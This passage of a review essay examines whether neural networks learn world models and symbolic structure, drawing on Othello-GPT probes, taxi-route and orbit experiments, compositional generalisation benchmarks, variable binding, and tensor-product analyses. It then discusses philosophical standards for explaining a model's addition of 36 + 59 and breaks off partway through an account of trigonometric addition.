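Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same board. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. Linear probes had done badly at reading colour because they can't combine ownership with whose turn it is. When they were trained to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent. The researchers could also change a disc's owner inside the network just by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activity. The predicted moves then matched the edited board with an average of 0.10 errors.

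Even high probe accuracy can be misleading, because many squares are easy to guess from the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the Othello probes with summaries of the game that do not account for discs changing colour. The most detailed summary is effectively the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The paper concludes that the evidence for a world model is strongest when probes classify discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. The finding also does not seem to depend on one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and report up to 99 percent accuracy in recovering the board layout.

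Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained only to predict tokens must rely on surface statistics. It doesn't answer the octopus argument, because nothing connects its internal representation of the board to physical discs on a table. Othello also has only 64 squares, and the moves determine exactly what is on each one, whereas ordinary text doesn't fully determine the state of the people and places it describes.

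### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT has to recompute the board from the whole list of moves each time a move is added, whereas a person following the game would update the board they already had. The model has eight layers, a game can last 60 moves, and the early layers can't use the finished board from the previous move.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that OthelloGPT works out the state of the board using many rules that each cover a small part of it. For example, when someone has played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule makes the network more likely to classify B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, but the rule also applies when B4 or C4 is the player's own, and the network then takes more layers to reach the correct answer.

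The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. For about 91 percent of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, the researchers found a neuron that detected the pattern, or a group of patterns including it, with few misses or false alarms. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which helps because corners and edges are more often legal late in the game. The researchers don't rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm, but their best guess is that it hasn't.

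Nanda and colleagues had already found that the board doesn't fully explain the network's predictions. From about the middle of a game, the network often predicted the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. This happened more often towards the end, when fewer squares were empty and each was more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may have been enough. But editing the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network was still using it.

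The local rules describe how the network arrives at a board, and the interventions show that the board affects its moves. The rules are therefore compatible with a world model, although some people take them as evidence against one. They do give a reason to expect mistakes in rare positions, where several rules may be wrong at once.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can almost always predict a legal move without any knowledge of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

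They wanted a test that would detect such a program. They treated the world as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and said that a model recovers this world if, from every state, it allows exactly the sequences that the rules allow. This definition leads to two measures. If two sequences end in the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they end in different states, it should identify the continuations that are possible from only one of those states.

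Their main example was Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers on directions such as "north" and "east". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variations to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. Each then had to give directions between pairs of points it had not seen together. At least 96 percent of each transformer's routes were possible, and the first transformer found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. Probes recovered the current intersection with at least 91 percent accuracy.

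The transformers did much worse on the new measures. When two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the transformers treated them alike in only 10, 5 and 50 percent of cases respectively. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk transformer's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate looked far more like Manhattan, so the number of errors alone does not explain the result.

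Next they added detours by sometimes replacing the transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one. They did the same with two Othello networks from Li and colleagues, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The table gives the share of routes or games that stayed legal throughout.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% of moves | 50% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
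| Taxi: shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi: shortest routes with variations | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi: random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello: championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello: random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

Training on random behaviour produced much more robust networks than training on skilled behaviour. A likely reason is that good drivers and players rarely show what to do after a strange move. The network trained on championship games also had far fewer games to learn from. The network trained on random Othello games scored between 98 and 100 percent on the new, stricter measures, which supports what Li and colleagues had claimed about it.

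The random-walk taxi transformer is the hardest case to judge. It produced the impossible map, yet it coped with detours at half its turns. Its score of 50 percent also looks worse than it is, because a pair of routes failed if the transformer was inconsistent about any one of 30 sampled continuations. If inconsistencies were independent, a transformer that was consistent about 98 percent of continuations would pass only about 55 percent of the time. The measure also requires a minimum probability for counting a continuation as allowed, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1 percent per token. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that needs no such minimum and uses adversarial sequences, which are chosen to provoke errors.

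The test on large language models used puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of statements left the same seatings open, it judged further statements the same way under both sets in only 21 percent of cases. The other seven models scored between 8 and 53 percent. Again, one inconsistent judgment was enough to fail a case. The models also wrote out their reasoning, so a failure may come from a slip in one step rather than a faulty picture of the seats. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to 2026 systems.

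### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicted where planets would be but didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with gravity, which also accounts for falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the force that causes them.

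They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then gave it a little further training on a new task, which was to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force as:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The test is based on the idea that a learner with the right model of the world needs only a few examples, because it already groups situations in the right way. After training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted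 its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it used the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the comparison model was given the masses, while the transformer would have had to infer them from the orbits. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly does, because the mass cancels out of the equation for its acceleration. A star's slight wobble could reveal a planet's mass, but the transformer received positions in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.005 of that distance. Missing masses don't explain why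 three of the five formulas leave out distance, though a formula fitted to poor predictions need not correspond to anything inside the network.

The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, as Kepler described. The transformer could predict the data perfectly without learning anything like a force. Its failure to learn the deeper explanation is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee such learning, but weaker evidence about what it would learn from data that only the deeper explanation could predict.

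*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why forces did not emerge, and its title indicates a role for inductive biases, the kinds of pattern a learner favours when it has few examples. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network that did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

Vafa and colleagues' 2025 experiments also included Othello. When they retrained a network to output the board, it often produced one with some wrong squares but the same legal moves as the true board. On new tasks, networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. This only partly fits Shai and colleagues' account of prediction, since two boards with the same legal moves now can lead to different legal moves later. A network may therefore keep track of the whole board to predict moves but make little use of it when learning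 another task.

### How much a world model has to do

Researchers who agree on these results still disagree about whether to call them evidence of world models. *Beyond World Models* (2025) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition. Li and colleagues define a world model as an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. On a common reading, this means that an internal structure must mirror the relations in some domain and the system's success must depend on that structure, and Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board meets both conditions.

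Vafa and colleagues use stricter tests in two papers. In 2024 they required a model to be consistent over every sequence that the rules allow. The network trained on random Othello games comes very close to meeting this requirement, but the taxi transformers do not. In 2025 they required a learner to rely on the same states when it is given a new task, and Othello networks do badly on this test. *From Kepler to Newton* describes world models as capturing the simple mechanisms that determine why something happens, which a perfect table of planetary positions would not do.

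Perfect consistency is too strict a requirement. People find their way around cities with mental maps that leave out streets and get angles wrong, and few would say that they have no map. But the degree of consistency matters. The detour results show that a taxi transformer with a 97 percent record on shortest routes is of little use to a driver who misses a turn.

Some researchers also require the ability to plan, as someone with a map can try out a route before taking it and choose another if a bridge is closed. The Othello edits show that the network's next move depends on its internal representation of the board, but not that it can simulate later moves and compare the results, which it had no reason to learn from random moves. There is evidence that Leela, a chess network trained to choose strong moves, looks ahead to some extent. Finding the shortest route looks like planning, but the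 taxi transformers trained on shortest routes could not find a new one after a few wrong turns.

Showing that a model understands the world takes more argument than showing that it has a world model. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. It says Ng is right about Othello if "understanding" means only that, but any broader claim needs evidence from outside the game. The paper also distinguishes reasoning with a model one already has from being able to acquire another. Othello-GPT learned its representation of the board from 20 million games, and no experiment has shown that it can work out the board of a different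 game from a few.

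## Whether neural networks carry out symbolic operations

A program that reverses lists will reverse any list, whether it holds letters, birthdays or moves in Othello. Reversal is symbolic because it works the same way whatever the list contains, and because it acts on parts that can recur in other combinations. Nobody designs a transformer to carry out symbolic operations, but training might still produce them.

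A perfect test score does not prove that a neural network carries out symbolic operations. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with two names, one verb and only four sentences. If the names are Ann and Bea and the verb is "sees", a speaker could memorise all four sentences without breaking them into words and never make a mistake. In a larger language, memorising fails when the speaker needs a combination they haven't memorised. Researchers therefore test networks on combinations kept out of the training data.

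### New words and new structures

Large language models learn from text that contains almost every English construction, so it is hard to find a sentence that uses familiar words in a way that is new to them. Researchers therefore train networks from scratch on artificial benchmarks. In SCAN, the network translates commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In one version, "jump" appears in the training set only as a single one-word command, and the test includes commands like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". In COGS, the network translates sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" might occur only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test.

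These tests put familiar words into familiar structures. Harder tests require structures that never occurred in training. For example, the training sentences may attach prepositional phrases only to objects ("Emma saw the dog on the mat"), while the test attaches one to the subject ("The dog on the mat saw Emma"). Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are almost perfect when only the combination of word and structure is new, but fail almost completely when the structure is new.

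How well a neural network handles new word combinations depends on the benchmark. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a plain transformer for comparison. It got about 6 percent of the COGS items with new word combinations wrong, and over 99 percent of the SCAN items with "jump" wrong.

The poor results may be due partly to how the tests are written. COGS translates "A balloon was drawn by Emma" into a formula that numbers the balloon 1 and the drawing 3, their word positions counting from 0. A network could work out who drew what and still fail because it wrote the wrong number. The training data can also mislead a network. If prepositional phrases modify only objects in training, they always come late in the sentence, and a network may learn to expect them only there. Millière and Buckner cite work by Z. Wu, Qiu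 and colleagues (2024), who removed accidental patterns like these from the training data without changing what the sentences meant. Standard transformers then did markedly better on new structures.

### Practice with invented languages

Lake and Baroni used meta-learning to train a small transformer directly to combine words. They trained it on 100,000 problems, each with its own randomly generated miniature language. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it had to infer each new language from the examples in its input.

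The meanings were rows of coloured circles. Suppose "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Someone who has worked this out can interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green and the part after gives blue, so swapping them gives blue, green, red, green.

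On a test of this kind, twenty-five people gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time, and the network did so 82.4 percent of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 percent and the network 77.8 percent. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had put people's typical mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rate they had observed.

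The same approach cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99 percent to 0.22 percent. But it failed every time on SCAN's longer outputs and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni reported these failures and concluded that their method doesn't automatically handle forms of generalisation the network has not practised. They nevertheless wrote in their summary that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

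Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a released version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples from the original test, generated 100 new phrases for the network to interpret, and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network interpreted 51 phrases correctly under every assignment but got 25 wrong every time.

One phrase of made-up words meant "red surround blue after blue thrice", for which the correct answer is three blues, then red, blue, red. The network gave this answer in only 46 percent of cases, or 64 percent when Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples. They contrast this with "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which the network could interpret. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the correct answer to the second phrase is six blue circles, which a network can get right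 without working out the order.

Goodale and Mascarenhas's other findings are harder to reconcile with symbolic rules. With the examples in their original order, accuracy on the first phrase was 62 percent when green replaced blue but 16 percent when yellow did, although a symbolic rule should work equally well for any colour. The practice languages had included words that repeat a colour two to eight times, and the network could not learn a word that meant "once" or "nine times". New versions trained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though their training had included three and five repetitions.

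*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, a 2025 paper, also reports several examples in which the same network fails to combine words correctly. Neither critique compares the network with people on the new phrases. People would surely manage "four times" after seeing three and five, but they might also struggle with some of the longer phrases.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that even a perfect score wouldn't explain why certain abilities always come together, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. This is a fair reading of the 1988 argument. It means that no behavioural test could meet the challenge, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

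### Keeping track of who has what

To answer a question about "Ann lives in Rome and Bea lives in Oslo", a language model has to link Ann to Rome and Bea to Oslo. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that models do this with patterns of activity, which they called binding identifiers. The model adds a matching pair of patterns to its representations of Ann and Rome, and another matching pair to those of Bea and Oslo. When researchers swap Ann's pattern with Bea's, the model answers as if Ann lived in Oslo.

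*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) summarises the evidence for these identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt found them in every sufficiently large model from two families, Pythia and LLaMA, and could transfer them from one task to another. An identifier therefore functions partly like a variable, since it links two items regardless of what they are.

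Wu and colleagues studied how a network acquires such an ability in the first place. They trained a transformer with 12 layers on short programs in which each line gives a variable either a number or the value of another variable. The last line asks for the value of one variable. Their programs had 17 lines, but a shorter one shows what the network has to do:

- Line 1: m = 5
- Line 2: b = m
- Line 3: k = 2
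- Line 4: j = k
- Line 5: w = j
- Query: w

A person can solve it by hand by working back from the query. Line 5 sets w to the value of j, line 4 sets j to the value of k, and line 3 sets k to 2, so the answer is 2, after three steps. Lines 1 and 2 are distractors.

The network learned this in stages. At first it learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12 percent of the time. It then favoured numbers on the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56 percent because long chains often start there. In the program above, this shortcut would give the wrong answer, 5. Later in training, its accuracy passed 99.9 percent on programs it had not seen.

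To find out how it did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, for instance from 2 to 7, and copied parts of the resulting activity into a run of the original program. If the network then answered 7, the copied part carried the number. In programs that the shortcut can't solve, the number mostly moved along the chain, which in our example would be from the 2 on line 3 to the k on line 4, then to the j on line 5 and finally to the query. One attention head in the eighth layer took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses some of its components instead of learning each step separately.

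Wu and colleagues also found that the network stores numbers and variable names in different parts of its activity. Swapping only the part for numbers between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92 percent of cases, and swapping only the part for names did so in 87 percent.

This is good evidence of a procedure that works for any letter and any digit. A Python interpreter can follow a chain of any length, but here each step used about one layer, so a 12-layer network would run out of layers on a long chain unless it could write down intermediate results. The programs never required more than four steps, and on four-step programs the researchers could trace the number only partway. The network also still used its early shortcut when the answer was on line 1.

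### Variables and syllogisms in pretrained models

Wu and colleagues' network learned only these programs. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for symbolic operations in models that had learned from ordinary text. Their main task resembles Marcus's "ga ti ga" experiment with infants. The model is given a few sequences in which the first and third words are the same, then has to supply the third word of a new one, such as "lamp goat".

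On this account, three groups of attention heads each carry out one step. Heads in the early layers replace the words with variables according to how they relate to one another, so "lamp goat" becomes "A B". Heads in the middle layers apply the pattern from the examples and predict that A comes next. Heads in later layers then turn A back into "lamp". If so, the middle step is symbolic in the full sense, because it would be the same for any two words.

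Such a mechanism need not determine the model's answer. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how language models complete syllogisms of the form "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are ...". They found a circuit that suppresses B, the term the two premises share, and so leaves C as the answer. The circuit works largely regardless of content, but other attention heads carry knowledge about the world and can override it. After "All dogs are birds, all birds are fish, therefore all dogs are", the circuit would favour "fish", while general knowledge about dogs would favour something like "mammals".

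This result may explain why language models show the same belief bias as people. A model may have a general rule, but what it has learned about dogs may override that rule.

### Replacing a network's activity with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim than any of these papers. They hypothesize that ordinary networks learn much the same scheme as the tensor-product binding of Paul Smolensky, who is a co-author.

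In their terms, the sentence "cats chase dogs" has three fillers (the words) and three roles (subject, verb and object). Their method, DISCOVER, tries to match the network's activity E with an equation:

E ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

fᵢ is a pattern for a filler and rᵢ is a pattern for its role. The symbol ⊗ binds them, as in the example of Jerry and Paul. W stretches and rotates the total, and b shifts it. The researchers decide in advance what the roles are. Training then finds the values of fᵢ, rᵢ, W and b that bring the equation's output closest to the network's activity. The researchers then replace the activity with that output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

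They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When the roles counted each letter's position from both ends of the list, the equation could substitute for the network's activity with an average accuracy of at least 97 percent, for all four network designs and all three tasks. An equation that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did badly, except for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order is irrelevant.

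McCoy and colleagues also tried roles based on each letter's neighbours, much like the coding in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. The equation then had 729 roles instead of 21 but fit worse, so a good fit doesn't come just from having more numbers to adjust.

They then examined the activity of seven large language models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, at the full stop that ends a sentence. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the equation preserved everything needed to reconstruct the sentence. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. So the models' record of a sentence at its full stop has structure, but that structure seems to be mainly word order rather than the grammatical tree a linguist would draw.

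The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model had to do arithmetic, solve syllogisms, predict the output of short Python programs and transform English sentences in three ways, for instance from active to passive. At every layer, McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's activity for the parts of the input that varied. When they used roles designed for each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

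### Editing one part at a time

If the activity really is a sum of bound parts, researchers should be able to subtract one part and add another. Given "−2 + 3 × −4", GPT-OSS answers −14. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the pattern for 3 in its role and added the pattern for 8 in the same role, and the model should then have answered −34. They could also leave a word as it was and change its role. Some of their results were:

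| Edit to the model's activity | Model answered as predicted |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Average over all 31 types of edit | 90.3% |

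The researchers could usually replace a word by editing only the activity at that word. To move a word to a new role, they also had to edit the activity at other words, so the model seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

All this would still be possible if the network had a separate, unrelated pattern for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", which would be another form of the memorised list. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network stored pairs as unrelated wholes, the equation could place the leftover items correctly only by chance. Three such items have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so it would be right one time in six. It did far better than that for almost every network, though not for GPT-OSS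 doing arithmetic.

This is the best evidence so far that networks represent wholes by combining reusable parts, but it does not show how they combine them. McCoy and colleagues assigned the roles with rules they had written for each task, so a human analysis of the sentence or program supplied the structure that the network has to find on its own. They acknowledge that they studied the finished representations and not the process that builds them. A short symbolic program could also solve their tasks perfectly, which is not true of most uses of language.

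### Why "approximately" matters

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are nearly, but not exactly, symbol systems. They call this view limitivism, after Smolensky's idea that networks would match symbol systems exactly only in an ideal limit. One reason they give is that their edits usually worked but sometimes failed. This is weak evidence by itself, because some edits to a perfect symbol system would also fail if the researchers' equation described the system imperfectly.

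Another of their findings supports the view better. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's activity at the full stop, and it got 71 percent of them exactly right. When they gave it the equation's cleaner version of the same activity, which it had never seen in training, it got 96 percent right. They infer that the model's activity contains a symbolic structure blurred by something else. The blur could be noise or information the model needs for other purposes, such as predicting the next sentence.

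A strict symbolist can read all this as showing that symbolists were right. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a network would succeed only by implementing a symbol system, and researchers who look inside successful networks keep finding variables, roles and fillers. Networks fail where this structure is missing, as Lake and Baroni's does when it has to repeat something four times.

She would still find the explanation incomplete, because nothing in a network's design guarantees that a network with one ability will also have related ones. McCoy and colleagues raise this problem when they ask why networks with such orderly representations often fail on a word like "hedgehog" in a new position. They suggest that a network may build orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They compare this to an older system that learned a separate vector for each word, in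 which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place.

A connectionist will point out that nobody gave these networks symbols. The roles and fillers developed through small adjustments to weights, alongside shortcuts and competing knowledge that a symbolic description leaves out. The 2026 paper finds symbolic structure inside the networks, but Griffiths and colleagues, who include both Lake and McCoy, note that researchers also need a theory of when one system counts as implementing another. Without one, if a network's behaviour follows the symbolic description nine times out of ten, both sides can claim that it supports their view.

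The tenth case could help decide between them. If symbolic rules are only approximations, a connectionist account of GPT-OSS should predict which edits will fail and what the model will answer instead. McCoy and colleagues leave that to future work.

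## What counts as explaining a learned system

People can agree about every experiment on a network and still disagree about whether anyone has explained what it does. Philosophers and scientists developed several standards for explanations long before today's language models. We can compare these standards by asking what would explain a language model's answer of 95 when a user asks it for 36 + 59.

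### Problem, procedure and hardware

David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing machine requires explaining it at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why it solves that one. A cash register adds because addition, unlike multiplication, fits the rules we expect shopping to follow: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the items shouldn't matter, paying for the goods in two piles shouldn't change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price.

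The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might use decimal digits and carry from right to left, or use binary. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as metal wheels or transistors. An answer at one level only loosely constrains the answers at the others.

At the computational level, it is harder to say what problem a language model solves than what problem a cash register solves. Manufacturers build a register to add, but developers pretrain a language model to predict text, and adding is one of many skills that help it do so. In "Embers of Autoregression", McCoy and colleagues treated the problem as prediction, while someone studying arithmetic may prefer to treat it as addition. Both descriptions give 95 here, but they would give different answers for a sum that people usually get wrong in print.

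### Parts, and what happens when someone changes them

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 that explaining something in biology often means describing its mechanism. Millière and Buckner summarise their definition of a mechanism as an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. In a neural network, the phenomenon is the network's behaviour on some task, and the mechanism is usually a circuit. A list of the neurons that are active during addition does not yet explain how a model adds, because it doesn't show how those neurons are organised.

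In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward emphasized intervention, arguing that an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Similarly, a successful probe shows that a model's internal activity predicts some feature, but researchers have to change that activity to learn whether it affects what the model does, as they did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Woodward also valued relations that continue to hold under many different changes, as a rule for adding does by covering every pair of numbers rather than only 36 + 59.

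Changing a prompt counts as an intervention under his standard, so meeting the standard doesn't require looking inside a system. McCoy and colleagues intervened this way when they made a ciphered sentence less probable but kept the cipher the same.

### Predicting from beliefs and goals

Daniel Dennett proposed a test that requires even less knowledge of a system's internal workings. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player who assumes that a program wants to win and knows where the pieces are will predict its moves far better than an engineer who tries to calculate its voltages. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and goals.

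When we apply the stance to our sum, we assume that the model knows arithmetic and wants to answer correctly, so we predict 95. We would predict the same for a machine that looked the answer up in a table. The stance is also little help when the model gets a sum wrong. Dennett accepted that when a system breaks down, we have to consider its design or physical makeup.

### Explaining the training instead of the weights

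In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubted that anyone could give a short account of how a large trained network works. Programmers need fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights, which researchers can inspect individually and still not be able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

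Lillicrap and Kording argued that some skills can't be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where any short set of rules leaves out a lot that would improve play. Much of what people know about the world is also hard to compress. For example, people can't work out from a general principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. A system that deals with the world has to store such details. They therefore recommended explaining a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule, which fit on a few pages, and treating the training data as the part that has no short description.

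Explaining a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule is useful to someone who wants to build a different network. It doesn't explain why a particular model answers 95 and not 85, because the same three things would produce a model that answers 85 if the training text consistently contained that mistake. Prince and Pinker made a similar complaint about networks that can learn almost anything.

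Addition is also a poor example of an incompressible skill, since schoolchildren learn a short procedure for it. A network might still add by a more complicated method of its own, but we would have to examine the network to find out. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that a successful description would be good enough for someone to write a working network directly, without training it.

### Chomsky, Norvig and the two cultures

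In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, Steven Pinker asked Noam Chomsky about the success of statistical models of language. Chomsky replied that the field "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data", a notion of success he called novel. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig took him to mean that accurate prediction is engineering, and that science should provide insight into why things are as they are. Norvig answered that science has always needed both, and that engineering success is evidence for a theory, though not proof.

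One of Norvig's examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". He tested it on a trillion words of English text. "I before E" alone was right 79 percent of the time, and adding "except after C" lowered this to 75 percent, because words such as "science" and "society" make CIE almost three times as common as CEI. A table of letter sequences would predict spelling much better, but Norvig conceded that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works. He thought a model would need information about sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from to provide that insight.

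Chomsky claimed that a statistical model could not distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order. Fernando Pereira trained a statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned the original sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. This refutes Chomsky's claim, but it doesn't explain what makes the original sentence grammatical.

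Norvig's most revealing example concerns handshakes. If n Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another, each shakes n − 1 hands, and counting this way includes every handshake twice. The total is:

h = n(n − 1) / 2

A table of handshake totals for zero to nine justices gives the same numbers as the formula. Norvig called the two the same theory, so any reason to prefer the formula must lie outside the theory. But he pointed out that the formula helps if Congress adds a justice. It gives 45 handshakes for ten justices, while the table stops at 36 for nine. By Woodward's standard, the formula is a better explanation because it gives the result of a change that the table doesn't cover.

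The exchange drew on a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Breiman estimated that 98 percent of statisticians assumed nature follows a fairly simple formula and used data to estimate the numbers in it. The other culture used whatever function best predicted new data, without expecting its form to resemble nature's. He warned the majority that their conclusions were about their model, and might be wrong about nature if the model was a poor match. Complex problems also often have several good models that fit about equally well.

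Language models belong to Breiman's second culture, but people now want an explanation of the predictive function itself. Chomsky's complaint was about whether such a function explains human language. Even if a model were worthless for that purpose, we could still ask how it adds numbers. Researchers can also look inside the model, change one part and run it again, which statisticians studying nature usually can't do with the systems they study.

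Researchers are less certain to find a short description inside a learned system. Norvig praised the ideal gas law for giving both prediction and insight while ignoring individual molecules. Lillicrap and Kording thought it was misleading to compare brains to gases, because gas molecules are interchangeable and each brain cell may be unique.

### Five accounts of 36 + 59

One account is that the training text contains more correct sums than incorrect ones, so the correct answer is the most probable continuation. This explains why a model tends to be right, but not whether it calculates the answer. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and each answer takes less than 8 bits to store. Morris and colleagues estimate that models can memorize 3.6 bits per parameter, so the whole table would fit in about 22,000 parameters. GPT-J has 6 billion. A perfect score on these sums would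 therefore not show that a model adds.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in Transformer Circuits Thread how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They traced how features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular properties, influence one another. Two pathways work in parallel. In one, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so the rough estimate replaces the carrying that people do on paper.

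The feature for final digits 6 and 9 also appeared in texts with no plus sign. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is strong evidence by Woodward's standard, because a specific change inside the model had the effect they expected. They did not work out how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

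Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that each model represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The circles work like dials. On a dial with T marks, the number a sits at this angle:

angle = 360° × a / T

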